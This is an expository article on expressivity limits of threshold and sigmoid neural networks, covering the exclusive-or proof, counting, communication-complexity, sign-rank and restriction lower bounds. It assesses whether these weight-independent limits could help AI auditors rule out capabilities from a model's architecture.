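# Can a neural network's architecture alone rule out a behaviour? Expressivity limits from threshold-circuit theory as an auditing tool

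## Neural networks as circuits, and what a weight-independent limit says

A neural network is a fixed pattern of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Its designers first choose the architecture, which includes the layers and their widths, the connections, the function each unit applies, and the precision of the arithmetic. Training then sets the weights. Most attempts to find out what a network can do start from the trained weights, either by running the network or by examining its internals. Theorists can also use circuit complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that measures how many components a computation needs, to prove that for some architectures and functions, no choice of weights makes the network compute the function. Such a result is called a weight-independent limit, and it holds however the network is trained.

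A result like that could be useful to AI auditors, who check for a company or a regulator what a system can and cannot do. If a dangerous capability needs more layers or units than a model has, an auditor could rule it out from the model's specification, without seeing the weights. How far auditors can rely on this depends on exactly what the theorems cover, so the definitions need particular care.

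### Gates, wires and depth

A feedforward network passes values from inputs to output without loops. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) sets out the standard model, in which each gate (engineers call it a unit or neuron) outputs φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + θ). Here x₁, …, xₘ are the values arriving on the gate's incoming wires, w₁, …, wₘ are the wires' weights, which are real numbers, θ is a constant called the bias, and φ is the activation function. Theorists measure a network by its number of gates, its number of wires, and its depth, which is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

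They usually take the input to be a string of bits and the output to be a single bit. Computers store text and images as bits, so any yes-or-no question about them is a function from bit strings to one bit.

The simplest gate is the threshold gate, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. Kane and Williams (2015), in *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds*, trace its study to the 1940s, when it served as a model of the "all-or-none character of nervous activity". A threshold gate with two inputs of weight 1 computes AND if its threshold is 2 and OR if its threshold is 1. With three inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 2, it computes a majority vote. A threshold circuit is a feedforward network made only of threshold gates.

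Most modern networks use smoother activations. A sigmoid gate, for example, applies 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so its output lies strictly between 0 and 1. Reading a yes-or-no answer from such a network requires a convention, usually a cut-off. The network computes a function with separation ε if, for some value τ, its output is at most τ on every "no" input and more than τ + ε on every "yes" input. Theorists also study the case ε = 0, where the two kinds of output may be arbitrarily close together, though finite-precision hardware may be unable to distinguish them.

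Two functions are common test cases. Parity is 1 when a string contains an odd number of 1s, so 10110 gives 1 and 10010 gives 0. Inner product mod 2 takes two strings of equal length, counts the positions where both have a 1, and outputs 1 if that count is odd. For 1101 and 1011 the count is two, so the answer is 0, and for 1101 and 1010 the count is one, so the answer is 1. Both functions are easy to compute by hand, but parity is awkward for a network because flipping any single bit flips the answer, so a circuit can't ignore any part of the input.

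### One gate cannot compute exclusive-or

Parity on two bits is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Suppose a single threshold gate with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t computed it. Each of the four possible inputs then places a condition on w₁, w₂ and t.

| x₁ | x₂ | Exclusive-or | Condition on the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ t |
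| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t. The top row makes t positive, so 2t > t and therefore w₁ + w₂ > t. But the bottom row requires w₁ + w₂ < t. No three numbers satisfy all four conditions, so no such gate exists.

This proves a weight-independent limit, because the argument requires only that the weights are real numbers. It therefore covers even weights that no training run would reach. The limit also extends to longer inputs. If a single gate computed the parity of a hundred bits, fixing ninety-eight of them at 0 would leave a gate that computes exclusive-or on the other two. Similarly, if a single gate computed inner product mod 2, fixing the second string to 1 in two positions and 0 elsewhere would leave a gate that computes exclusive-or on the first string's bits in those positions. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved many limits on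 single gates in the 1960s.

A second layer removes this limit. One gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and another outputs 1 when both are. An output gate with weight +1 on the first, weight −1 on the second and a threshold of 1 then computes exclusive-or, using three gates and six wires in total. The same method computes parity on n bits. The first layer has n gates, where the k-th outputs 1 if at least k of the inputs are 1, and the output gate's weights alternate between +1 and −1. When the input contains m ones, exactly the first m gates output 1, and their alternating sum is 1 if m is odd and 0 if m is even. For a hundred bits this takes 101 gates and 10,100 wires.

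### Why a limit has to mention size

Two layers are enough to compute any function on n bits, even one without parity's regular structure. The construction starts with a table of the function's values on all 2ⁿ inputs. Each row with value 1 gets a first-layer gate that outputs 1 only for that row's input. The gate has weight +1 wherever the row has a 1, weight −1 wherever it has a 0, and a threshold equal to the number of 1s in the row. Any other input falls short of the threshold by at least one. An OR gate in the second layer combines the outputs. Kane and Williams credit Minsky and Papert with the fact that two layers and 2^O(n) threshold gates, a number exponential in n, are enough for any such function.

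A two-layer network can therefore compute any Boolean function if it has enough gates, so a limit on what such a network can compute is usually wrong unless it specifies a size. The table is impractical, since for the parity of 100 bits it needs about 6 × 10²⁹ first-layer gates, while the counting construction needs 100. A proof that a network needs at least a certain number of gates to compute a function is called a lower bound. Even a correct lower bound can be useless to an auditor, because a proof that some task needs at least a thousand gates excludes nothing about a model with billions of them. Such a bound is called vacuous at that size.

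Theorists often study how circuit size grows with input length rather than fixing a particular size. They take a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and classify functions by the growth they require. TC0 is the class of functions that threshold circuits can compute with a constant number of layers and a number of gates that grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n. Parity is in TC0 because two layers and n + 1 gates suffice. Multiplication of two n-bit numbers is also in TC0. In the version relevant here, the circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated, and there may be no efficient procedure for constructing them. A limit on such families therefore applies to any weights, however they were obtained.

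NC1 allows more depth than TC0 but only small gates. *Topology inside NC^1* (Allender, Pochuev and colleagues, 2026) defines it by circuits whose gates have a bounded number of inputs (two is enough) and whose depth grows with the logarithm of n. Parity is in NC1 as well, because a circuit can take the exclusive-or of neighbouring bits, then of neighbouring results, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 bits. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. One problem that probably separates the two is deciding whether a ball that starts under the first of five cups is still under the first cup after a long list of shuffles. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) notes that multiplying out such a string of rearrangements of five objects is complete for NC1, meaning that every problem in the class translates into it. If a constant-depth threshold circuit of polynomial size could track the ball, NC1 would therefore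 equal TC0. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is strictly smaller, but nobody has proved it, so any limit that rests on this belief is conditional.

The table has a counterpart for networks that handle continuous quantities. Classical universal approximation theorems, which Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, show that a shallow network with any non-polynomial activation can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, given enough units. These theorems assume infinitely precise real numbers, which no computer has. Park and colleagues instead used floating-point numbers, the rounded format that real hardware uses, and obtained a result that is stronger in one respect. With ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and most other activations in practical use, a four-layer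 network can represent every function from floating-point inputs to floating-point outputs exactly, not just approximately, over nearly the whole range of the format.

They also found exceptions. A network whose activation is a correctly rounded cosine cannot give different outputs for zero and for the smallest positive number in the format (about 0.00000006 in 16-bit arithmetic) if it must also handle inputs of a few thousand. Cosine is so flat around zero that both inputs leave the first layer as the same value, and no later layer can restore the difference. A first-layer weight large enough to separate them would overflow on the larger inputs. This limit holds at every width and depth, which is rare, and it depends entirely on the activation and the rounding. For activations used in practice, "a neural network cannot do X" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the size, depth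 and precision.

### The form of the certificate

An inability claim is a statement that a system cannot do a specified thing. To support such a claim, an auditor would like a certificate that, for a given architecture and function, every choice of weights gives a wrong answer on at least one input.

For every setting of the weights, the network fails on some input, but that input may change with the weights. A gate that computes OR agrees with exclusive-or everywhere except on (1, 1). A gate that outputs 1 only for (1, 0) gets (1, 1) right but fails on (0, 1). Every threshold gate fails on at least one input, but there is no input on which they all fail. The certificate therefore guarantees that a deployed model has a failing input without identifying it, and there may be only one among the 2ⁿ possible inputs.

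Testing examines one set of weights on a finite list of inputs. It can prove that a capability exists, but repeated failures don't rule out that another prompt would elicit it. Analysis of the weights can in principle cover all inputs, but its results apply only to those weights, which fine-tuning (further training on new data) changes. Only the architectural certificate would still hold after retraining, including retraining by someone who had stolen the model.

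It is also the hardest of the three to obtain. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow considers finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups. Proving that no efficient method exists would settle the P versus NP problem, which is still open. The proof would have to show that "every possible set of weights would fail", and then do the same for every other kind of efficient algorithm.

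### From the theorem to a deployed system

Whether a theorem of the right form applies to a model in use depends on the model's size, activation functions and numerical precision, the boundary of the system, the exactness of the failure, and the translation of a behaviour into a function. Even the simple exclusive-or proof can break down at each of these points except the last, which poses a different kind of difficulty.

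Two extra gates are enough to put a network outside a limit that depends on circuit size. Classes such as TC0 are also hard to apply because they describe how circuits grow with input length, while a deployed model has a fixed size. An auditor can't apply a theorem about growth to that model until someone works out the constants.

The limit also fails if the activation changes. A single unit that applies sin(πz/2) to the sum z of its two inputs outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four rows of the table, so it computes exclusive-or. Much deeper limits also may not carry over to other kinds of unit. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that the permanent, which is the determinant's formula without the minus signs, has no polynomial-size circuits of additions and multiplications. Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not yield the corresponding limit for circuits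 of AND, OR and NOT gates, which could be much more powerful.

Finite-precision arithmetic can preserve an expressivity limit or remove it. Ordinary rounding leaves the exclusive-or proof intact, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. But 8-bit integers that wrap around on overflow let a single threshold gate compute exclusive-or. If both weights are 100 and the threshold is 1, the sum of 200 on the input (1, 1) becomes −56, so the gate outputs 0. In exact arithmetic, a network with no activation function can compute only straight-line (affine) functions, but Park and colleagues show that in floating point, rounding errors alone let such networks represent every function on almost the whole range. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) similarly shows that programs that only add and multiply floating-point numbers, with no branches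 or loops, can reproduce any floating-point program that halts.

The system boundary separates a network from the software around it. A threshold gate with weights of −1 and −1 and a threshold of −1 computes NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1. A script can compute exclusive-or by calling this gate four times and doing nothing else except passing earlier outputs back in as inputs. Language models work in much the same way. One forward pass, a single run from input to output, produces one token (a word or part of a word), and the surrounding program appends it to the text and runs the model again. A limit on the forward pass therefore does not by itself establish a limit on the assistant.

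The theorem also rules out only exact computation. An OR gate still matches exclusive-or on three of the four inputs, and succeeding three times in four would be more than enough for many dangerous capabilities.

The theory gives the least help with translating a behaviour into a formal function. An auditor may want to know, for example, whether a model can find an exploitable flaw in a bank's software, but nobody has written that task as a function from bit strings to bits. To apply a theorem about parity or shuffled cups, the auditor would have to show that any network capable of the behaviour could also compute the theorem's function with a small, known amount of extra circuitry. Without that argument, a proof that the model cannot track a ball under five cups does not rule out its finding the flaw.

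## How it is proved that no choice of weights will do

The proof for exclusive-or uses one condition for each input and shows that these conditions contradict each other. The same method would give 2¹⁰⁰ conditions for the parity of 100 bits. In a two-layer circuit, the conditions on the output gate also depend on what the first layer does, so they are no longer simple inequalities. Theorists therefore pick a quantity that stays small in every small circuit, whatever its weights, and show that it must be large in any circuit that computes the function. The choice of quantity determines which weights and depths the resulting limit covers.

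### Counting

The simplest limit comes from comparing the number of possible weight settings with the number of possible functions. If an architecture has W weights and stores each in b bits, there are 2^(bW) ways to set them, so the network can compute at most 2^(bW) different functions. A yes-or-no function on n bits is a table with 2ⁿ entries, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) such tables. For five bits, that is about 4.3 billion functions. A network with three 8-bit weights has fewer than 17 million settings, so it cannot compute at least 99.6 percent of them.

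A model with a trillion 16-bit weights has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of weights. A table for 43 input bits has about 8.8 × 10¹² entries, so the count excludes nothing. A table for 44 input bits has about 1.76 × 10¹³ entries, some 1.6 trillion more than the number of bits in the weights. The model can therefore compute fewer than one in 2^(1.5 × 10¹²) of the possible functions of 44 bits, which is five and a half characters of plain text, and an even smaller fraction of the functions of longer inputs.

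This argument is the most robust method in this section because it assumes very little. It does not depend on the network's depth, activation functions or wiring. An auditor who did not know the architecture could add the length of its description, say a million bits, to the 1.6 × 10¹³ and reach the same conclusion. The count also covers a fixed program that runs the model many times and feeds its text back in, as long as the program brings in no outside information.

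Counting proves that some functions are beyond the model, but it does not show whether a particular task is one of them. Almost all the functions it excludes have no description much shorter than the full table of their outputs, so nobody could write one down. An auditor's one-page specification holds about 20,000 bits, so it can describe only roughly 2^20,000 different functions. The weights have 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) possible settings, which is far more, so the count cannot rule out any function the auditor could specify.

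The argument holds for real-valued weights even though they allow infinitely many settings, because most of those settings compute the same functions as others. Kane and Williams give a short proof, built on one by Donald Knuth, that two facts determine what a threshold gate computes: the number of inputs it accepts (outputs 1 on), and the sum of those inputs, added position by position. Suppose a gate with threshold t shares both facts with some different function. Removing the inputs that both accept leaves k inputs that only the gate accepts and k inputs that only the other function accepts, and the two groups have the same sum. Under the gate's weights, the first group must total at least kt and the second less than kt. But groups with equal sums must have equal weighted totals, so no such function exists.

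Exclusive-or accepts two inputs, 10 and 01, whose sum is (1, 1). Its negation also accepts two inputs, 00 and 11, with the same sum. Because the two functions differ but share the same count and sum, neither can be a threshold gate.

These facts amount to n + 1 whole numbers, each between 0 and 2ⁿ, so there are at most (2ⁿ + 1)^(n+1) different threshold gates on n inputs, whatever their weights. Kane and Williams apply the same reasoning to the output gate and show that there are at most 2^(c·n²s) two-layer circuits with s gates, for some constant c. Nearly every function on n bits therefore needs on the order of 2ⁿ/n² gates at two layers, even with real weights, though the proof doesn't show which functions these are.

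### Splitting the input between two people

To prove a limit for a specific function, one has to use some property of that function. One such property is its communication complexity, the number of bits people must exchange to compute it together. Alice holds half of the input and Bob holds the other half, and they send each other bits until both know the answer. They may use shared coin tosses, and on each input they may be wrong with probability up to a third. For some functions, they can do little better than have Alice send Bob her whole half. One of these is inner product mod 2, for which Benny Chor and Oded Goldreich proved that Alice and Bob must exchange about n/2 bits when each holds an n-bit string.

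Nisan (1994), in *The communication complexity of threshold gates*, turned this into a limit on circuits. He showed that two people can evaluate a threshold gate by exchanging very few bits. They could then evaluate a small circuit of these gates with little communication, by going through it gate by gate. Computing inner product requires them to exchange many bits, so no small circuit of threshold gates can compute it.

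Alice and Bob can evaluate a gate by exchanging few bits. A gate with m inputs might have any real weights, but some gate with whole-number weights of around m log m bits computes the same function, so they can use that one. Alice adds up the weights of her inputs that are 1 to get y. Bob subtracts his share of the sum from the threshold to get z. The gate's output depends only on whether y exceeds z. To find out, they use binary search to locate the highest binary digit in which y and z differ. They check whether the first halves of the two numbers match and, if so, whether the first three quarters do, and so on.

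Each of these questions takes only a few bits to answer. Alice and Bob use shared coin tosses to pick a random set of digit positions, each checks whether their own number has an odd or even count of 1s there, and one sends the result to the other. The results always match if the two pieces are equal and disagree half the time if they differ, so a few repetitions make an error unlikely. For a gate with a thousand inputs, the numbers have about ten thousand digits and the search takes about fourteen questions. Nisan's protocol uses a form of binary search that tolerates occasional wrong answers, and in general it needs a constant times log m bits.

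To evaluate a whole circuit, Alice and Bob take the gates in an order that puts each gate after the ones that feed it. Both know the outputs of all earlier gates, so they face the same kind of problem at every gate. If the circuit has s gates and the error at each is below 1/(3s), the total error stays below a third. The whole simulation uses about s log n bits of communication. Computing inner product requires about n/2 bits, so s must be at least a constant times n/log n.

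This bound holds for any weights. It also holds at any depth, because the amount Alice and Bob communicate depends on the number of gates, not the number of layers. Nisan obtained the same bound for disjointness, the question of whether two strings have no position where both are 1.

For inner product, Nisan's bound is slightly weaker than an earlier one. Roychowdhury, Orlitsky and Siu (1994), in *Lower bounds on threshold and related circuits via communication complexity*, used communication arguments to prove a bound proportional to n, without the logarithm. Their proof uses only basic features of the gates, so it covers larger families of gates, including all those whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. Their bound for inner product can't be improved by more than a constant factor, because a three-layer circuit can compute the function with 2n + 1 gates. It uses n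 gates that each AND a pair of bits, followed by the n + 1 gates of the parity construction.

Gate-by-gate simulation cannot give a much better bound for any other function. Alice can always send Bob her whole string and let him reply with the answer, which takes n + 1 bits for any function. Each gate in the simulation uses at least one bit, so a communication argument alone cannot rule out a circuit with more than n + 1 gates.

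### Exponential bounds at two layers

Much larger lower bounds have been proved for shallow circuits with small weights. *Threshold Circuits of Bounded Depth* (Hajnal, Maass and colleagues, 1993) proves that two-layer threshold circuits whose weights are whole numbers no larger than some polynomial in n need 2^(n/2) gates to compute inner product mod 2, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any exponential. These circuits are equivalent to majority circuits, because five copies of a wire have the same effect as one wire with a weight of 5.

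The proof starts at the output gate, whose weighted sum is at least the threshold k on every "yes" input and at most k − 1 on every "no" input. The average sum over "yes" inputs is therefore at least 1 higher than the average over "no" inputs. This difference comes from the first-layer gates. If the absolute values of the output gate's weights sum to A, then for at least one first-layer gate, the fraction of "yes" inputs on which it outputs 1 must differ from the fraction of "no" inputs on which it does so by at least 1/A. Hajnal and colleagues call such a gate a discriminator.

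The next step is to show that no first-layer gate can be a good discriminator for inner product. The function can be written as a table with a row for each of Alice's strings and a column for each of Bob's. By Lindsey's lemma, in any rectangle of this table (any set of rows crossed with any set of columns), the numbers of "yes" and "no" entries differ by at most 2^(3n/2), where n is the length of each string. For strings of 100 bits, that is a difference of at most 2¹⁵⁰ in a table with 2²⁰⁰ entries.

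When a gate has small weights, Alice's contribution to its sum takes only polynomially many values. For each value, the entries the gate accepts form one rectangle, so the accepted region consists of polynomially many rectangles, and the gate's margin is at most a polynomial times 2^(−n/2). Some gate must have a margin of at least 1/A, so the total A is at least 2^(n/2) divided by a polynomial. Each weight in that total is small, so the output gate must take input from exponentially many gates.

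The proof requires small weights only at the output gate. If the first-layer weights are arbitrary, Hajnal and colleagues sort the rows by Alice's contribution to a gate's sum and the columns by Bob's, so the region the gate accepts has a staircase edge. They cover this region with somewhat more rectangles, which lowers the bound to about 2^(n/3). Nisan proved an exponential bound for the same circuits with a different argument, in which Alice and Bob pick one first-layer gate at random and evaluate only that gate.

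The bound no longer holds with a third layer, because a three-layer circuit with 2n + 1 gates can compute inner product. Hajnal and colleagues wrote that they could not prove lower bounds for deeper circuits.

### Large weights on the output gate

The discriminator argument fails when the output gate has very large weights, since A may then be exponential even in a circuit with few gates. Jürgen Forster dealt with this case by measuring a different property of the table. Chattopadhyay and Mande (2017), in *Weights at the Bottom Matter When the Top is Heavy*, set out the method. Write the function as a table of +1s and −1s. Its sign rank is the smallest rank of any table of real numbers that has the same pattern of signs. (The rank is the number of rows that one needs in order to build all the others by adding and scaling.)

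Small circuits have small sign rank. In a circuit with s first-layer majority gates, the output gate multiplies each gate's table by a weight and adds up the s results. A majority gate on two n-bit strings has a table of rank about n, because Alice's contribution takes only about n different values and two of her strings with the same contribution give identical rows. The weighted sum therefore has rank at most about s × n, and the signs of its entries give the function's values. Multiplying a table by a large weight does not increase its rank, so this bound holds however large the output weights are.

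Forster proved that an N-by-N table of ±1 entries has sign rank at least N divided by the table's spectral norm, which is the most the table can stretch a vector when used as a linear map. The table for inner product has N = 2ⁿ, and its rows are at right angles to one another, so its spectral norm is 2^(n/2), the smallest value possible. Its sign rank is therefore at least 2^(n/2), and a threshold gate over majority gates needs at least about 2^(n/2)/n majority gates to compute inner product.

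Researchers still use sign rank for results of this kind. *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (2026) describes a function that polynomial-size circuits of this type can compute, but the AND of two copies requires a number of gates exponential in √n. Assessing an architecture one task at a time is therefore risky, since two tasks that small circuits can perform separately can require an exponentially larger circuit to perform together at the same depth.

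The method does not settle what happens when both layers have large weights. A single gate with large weights can compare two n-bit numbers, and its table has rank 2ⁿ, the maximum, so adding up the ranks no longer gives a useful bound. Chattopadhyay and Mande proved that a large sign rank alone can't show that a function is hard for two-layer circuits with unrestricted weights. In their example, Alice and Bob each hold a list of short strings, and the function tests whether the last place where the lists agree is odd-numbered. Two gates with large weights can test whether a pair of strings is equal, and an output gate whose weights double from one place to the next makes the last match outweigh the earlier ones. A two-layer circuit of linear size can therefore compute the function, even though its sign rank is exponential in n^(1/4).

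Kane and Williams list it as an open problem whether polynomial-size two-layer circuits with unrestricted weights can compute inner product mod 2. Mikael Goldmann, Johan Håstad and Alexander Razborov showed that three-layer circuits with small weights can simulate these circuits with only a polynomial increase in size. But three is also the smallest number of layers at which small-weight circuits can compute inner product in polynomial size, so the simulation does not settle the question.

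The rank of the table can also give limits for deep circuits, but only under an extra condition. Uchizawa and Abe (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Threshold Circuits of Sub-Linear Depth and Energy*, count how many gates output 1 at the same time, and call the largest such number the circuit's energy e. They proved that a circuit for disjointness with s gates, depth d and integer weights up to w must satisfy

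n ≤ e · d · (log s + log w + log n).

If few gates are active at once, few patterns of activity are possible. The circuit's table is a sum of one piece per pattern, and each piece has limited rank. If the depth and the energy (the maximum number of gates active at once) are both n^(1/3), and the weights are not too large, the circuit needs a number of gates exponential in n^(1/3) to compute disjointness. This is a strong bound for a depth that grows with the input. But the number of active gates usually depends on the weights, so an auditor who can't see the weights could apply the result only if the design itself capped that number. Without a cap, a two-layer circuit with a linear number of gates can compute disjointness.

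### Fixing most of the inputs

Communication arguments fail for parity because Alice only has to tell Bob whether her half of the input contains an odd number of 1s. Another method, which works for parity, is to fix most of a circuit's inputs and show that its gates stop responding to the rest. Theorists call this partial setting of the inputs a restriction.

A majority gate on 10,000 inputs outputs 1 if at least 5,000 of them are 1. If we fix all but two inputs by tossing coins, the output still depends on the two free inputs only when exactly 4,998 or 4,999 of the fixed inputs are 1, which happens about 1.6 percent of the time. Otherwise the gate becomes a constant.

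Suppose a two-layer circuit with 60 such gates in its first layer computed the parity of 10,000 bits. On average, the coin tosses leave fewer than one of the 60 gates undecided, so at least one outcome of the tosses leaves none undecided. The output gate then receives only constants and perhaps the two free inputs. It would have to compute the exclusive-or of those two inputs, or its opposite, which no single threshold gate can do.

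Gates with unequal weights need more care, because a gate could put most of its weight on the inputs that stay free. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks (1997), in *Size–Depth Tradeoffs for Threshold Circuits*, solved this by fitting the restriction to the circuit. If the first layer has m gates, they divide the inputs into m² + 1 blocks of nearly equal size, assign m random blocks to each gate, and leave one block free. For each gate, they then push a random number of its blocks, from 0 to m, "down" by giving each input the value that lowers the gate's weighted sum. They push the gate's other blocks "up" by giving each input the value that raises the sum.

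We can line up one gate's blocks with the "down" blocks first, then the free block, then the "up" blocks. One block in the line is a tipping block. The gate outputs 0 if this block and everything before it are down, and 1 if this block and everything after it are up, whatever the other inputs are. Its output can therefore depend on the free inputs only if the free block is the tipping block. The free block is equally likely to be in any of the m + 1 places, so the probability of this is at most 1/(m + 1). The probability that it happens for at least one of the m gates is at most m/(m + 1), which is less than 1. So some restriction makes every gate in the layer constant and still leaves about n/(m² + 1) inputs free.

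The argument uses only the sign of each weight, so it covers arbitrary real weights. However, it requires gates that can become exactly constant. A sigmoid gate never does, so the proof does not carry over directly to sigmoid networks.

Once the first layer is constant, the second layer takes only inputs and constants, so the circuit is one layer shallower. In a circuit with N gates, each round divides the number of free inputs by at most about N². After d − 1 rounds only the output gate is left, and fixing half of the remaining inputs is enough to make it constant too. A depth-d circuit with N gates therefore has some restriction that fixes its output while about n/(2N^(2(d−1))) inputs are still free. No restriction can fix the output of parity while any input is free, because flipping that input changes the answer. A circuit that computes parity must therefore have at least (n/2)^(1/(2(d−1)))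 gates.

To bound the number of wires, Impagliazzo and colleagues need only a restriction that leaves each first-layer gate depending on at most one free input, so that a single wire can replace the gate. This shows that the circuit must have at least n^(1+1/(3^(d−1)−1)) divided by about 4.24 wires.

| Depth | Gates needed for the parity of n bits | The same for n = 10,000 | Wires needed, apart from the constant |
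|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (n/2)^(1/2) | 71 | n^1.5 |
| 3 | (n/2)^(1/4) | 9 | n^1.125 |
| 4 | (n/2)^(1/6) | 5 | n^1.038 |
| 10 | (n/2)^(1/18) | 2 | n^1.00005 |

These were the first such bounds to hold at every fixed depth and for unrestricted weights, but they shrink quickly as layers are added. Most of that decline reflects a real drop in the number of wires parity needs. A more careful version of the proof replaces the 3 in the exponent with about 2.41, and there are circuits for parity whose wire count follows the same formula with about 1.62 in its place. Once the depth reaches about log log n, a number of wires proportional to n is enough.

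The gap between bound and construction is wider at two layers. For 10,000 bits, the proof shows that at least 71 gates are needed, while the counting construction uses 10,001. The restriction must leave at least one input free, but this isn't guaranteed once the first layer has more than about √n gates, so the method in this form cannot give a two-layer bound above √n.

### Combining restriction with counting

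Kane and Williams went further by not requiring every gate to become constant. They fixed some inputs at random, allowed some gates to remain non-constant, and used a counting argument to show that those gates were too few to compute the function of the remaining inputs.

Their restriction divides the inputs into k equal groups, leaves one random input free in each, and fixes the others by coin tosses. They proved that a threshold gate with any real weights then stays undecided with probability at most a constant times k/√n. A gate stays undecided only when the fixed part of its sum lands close to the threshold, in an interval as long as the combined weights of the free inputs. To bound the probability of this, the proof uses a 1943 lemma by John Littlewood and Cyril Offord that a weighted sum of coin tosses rarely lands in a short interval if many of the weights are at least as large as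 the interval's length. No gate is much more likely to stay undecided than the majority gate in the coin-tossing example.

They apply this to a function that Alexander Andreev introduced in 1987, which avoids the problem that counting doesn't identify a specific function. Half of the function's input is a table of answers. The other half is divided into groups of bits, and the parity of each group gives one bit of an address in the table. The output is the table's entry at that address. Suppose the table is 0110, for the addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11 in order, and the other half is 10 11. The parities are 1 and 0, so the address is 10 and the output is the third entry, which is 1.

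We now fill the table with a function that counting shows to be hard. The table has n/2 entries, so it describes a function on about log n bits, and most such functions need on the order of n/log² n gates in a two-layer circuit. We then apply the restriction to the address half, leaving one bit free in each group, so that each parity equals its free bit or the opposite of it. The restricted circuit therefore computes the hard function, apart from some flipped inputs, and must still contain about n/log² n gates. But the restriction made all but a fraction of about (log n)/√n of the original gates constant. Dividing n/log² n by this fraction shows that the original circuit had at least about n^1.5/log³ n gates. A similar calculation, in which surviving gates must depend on at least two free inputs, gives about n^2.5/log^3.5 n wires.

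A circuit for Andreev's function must work for every table, including the hard ones, so the proof needs only the existence of hard tables and never has to identify one. These bounds hold for two layers and any weights, and Kane and Williams prove them even for circuits that are correct on only slightly more than half of all inputs. The bounds are more significant than they may look, because before this work nobody had ruled out that two-layer circuits with a linear number of gates could compute everything a nondeterministic machine can compute in exponential time, a class that extends far beyond practical computation.

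Andreev's function is not hard enough to give a similar result for deeper circuits. Kane and Williams describe a three-layer circuit that computes it with O(n) majority gates, and a two-layer circuit that uses about n³/log n threshold gates. To prove a bound for three layers, they changed the function so that it encodes the table with an error-correcting code before the look-up. Any two different tables then give functions that agree on almost exactly half of their addresses. Each small two-layer circuit can do noticeably better than chance on only a few of these functions, and there are too few small circuits to cover all the tables. By the discriminator argument of Hajnal and colleagues, if a majority vote over two-layer circuits computes a function, at least one of those circuits must do better than chance on it. The bounds of about n^1.5 gates and n^2.5 wires therefore also hold for three-layer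 circuits whose output gate is a majority gate.

The n^1.5 gate bound for three layers remains the best known, according to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks*. A method of Williams's, which derives lower bounds from fast algorithms for analysing circuits, has raised the best size bound for two layers with unrestricted weights to about n^2.5. In either case, nobody has proved a lower bound for an explicit function that grows faster than every polynomial, and for three layers nobody has done so even when all the weights are small.

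## How far the proved limits reach in large, deep networks

The bounds for parity and inner product have explicit constants, so an auditor can calculate them for a real network's dimensions. At current network sizes, these bounds rule out almost nothing, and no better proof could change that for parity.

### The parity of a million bits

Impagliazzo and colleagues' bound for parity is (n/2)^(1/(2(d−1))) gates at depth d.

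| Depth | Gates needed for the parity of a million bits | Input length beyond which 1,000 gates are too few |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 708 | 2 × 10⁶ bits |
| 3 | 27 | 2 × 10¹² bits |
| 4 | 9 | 2 × 10¹⁸ bits |
| 6 | 4 | 2 × 10³⁰ bits |
| 10 | 3 | 2 × 10⁵⁴ bits |

*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* gives the bound without its constant, the division of n by 2. Omitting that division here would make little difference, changing the first two entries to 1,000 and 32. At three layers, the bound rules out a network of 1,000 gates only if the input is longer than 250 gigabytes. At six layers, the bound requires only four gates, which is weaker than counting the layers, since a six-layer network has at least six gates.

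The numbers are small mainly because parity is easy for a deep network. Twenty threshold gates in a chain can compute the parity of a million bits. The first gate outputs 1 if at least 524,288 of the inputs are 1, which gives the leading binary digit of the number of 1s. The second gate reads all the inputs, subtracts 524,288 from the count if the first gate output 1, and tests whether at least 262,144 remain, which gives the next digit. The twentieth gate gives the last digit, which is 1 exactly when the count is odd. A network with 20 layers therefore needs only one unit per layer, if every unit can read the whole input and the outputs of all earlier units.

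According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds*, Siu, Roychowdhury and Kailath proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of gates needed when weights are small. Both bounds are about d × n^(1/(d−1)) gates for depth d and n input bits. For a million bits, that is 3,000 gates at depth 3 and 46 at depth 10, up to a constant factor.

### Inner product and the number of gates per input bit

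Inner product mod 2 is a better test for deep networks, because Roychowdhury and colleagues proved that it needs a number of gates proportional to n at every depth. A short argument of the same kind gives the constant of proportionality. We sort Alice's rows and Bob's columns in the function's table in increasing order of what they contribute to the first gate's sum, then split each into a lower and an upper half. If the gate outputs 1 at the entry where the two upper halves begin, it outputs 1 wherever the upper halves meet, and if it outputs 0 at that entry, it outputs 0 wherever the lower halves meet.

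Keeping half the rows and half the columns is therefore enough to make the gate constant. Doing this for all s gates in turn leaves a rectangle with 2^(n−s) rows and as many columns, on which the circuit's output is constant. A rectangle on which inner product is constant has at most 2ⁿ entries, so 2(n − s) ≤ n, and the circuit has at least n/2 gates.

For two strings of a million bits each, a network therefore needs at least 500,000 threshold gates, whatever its weights and depth. A million gates, each computing the AND of one pair of bits, followed by the chain of 20 counting gates, are enough. The minimum thus lies between a quarter and a half of a gate per input bit.

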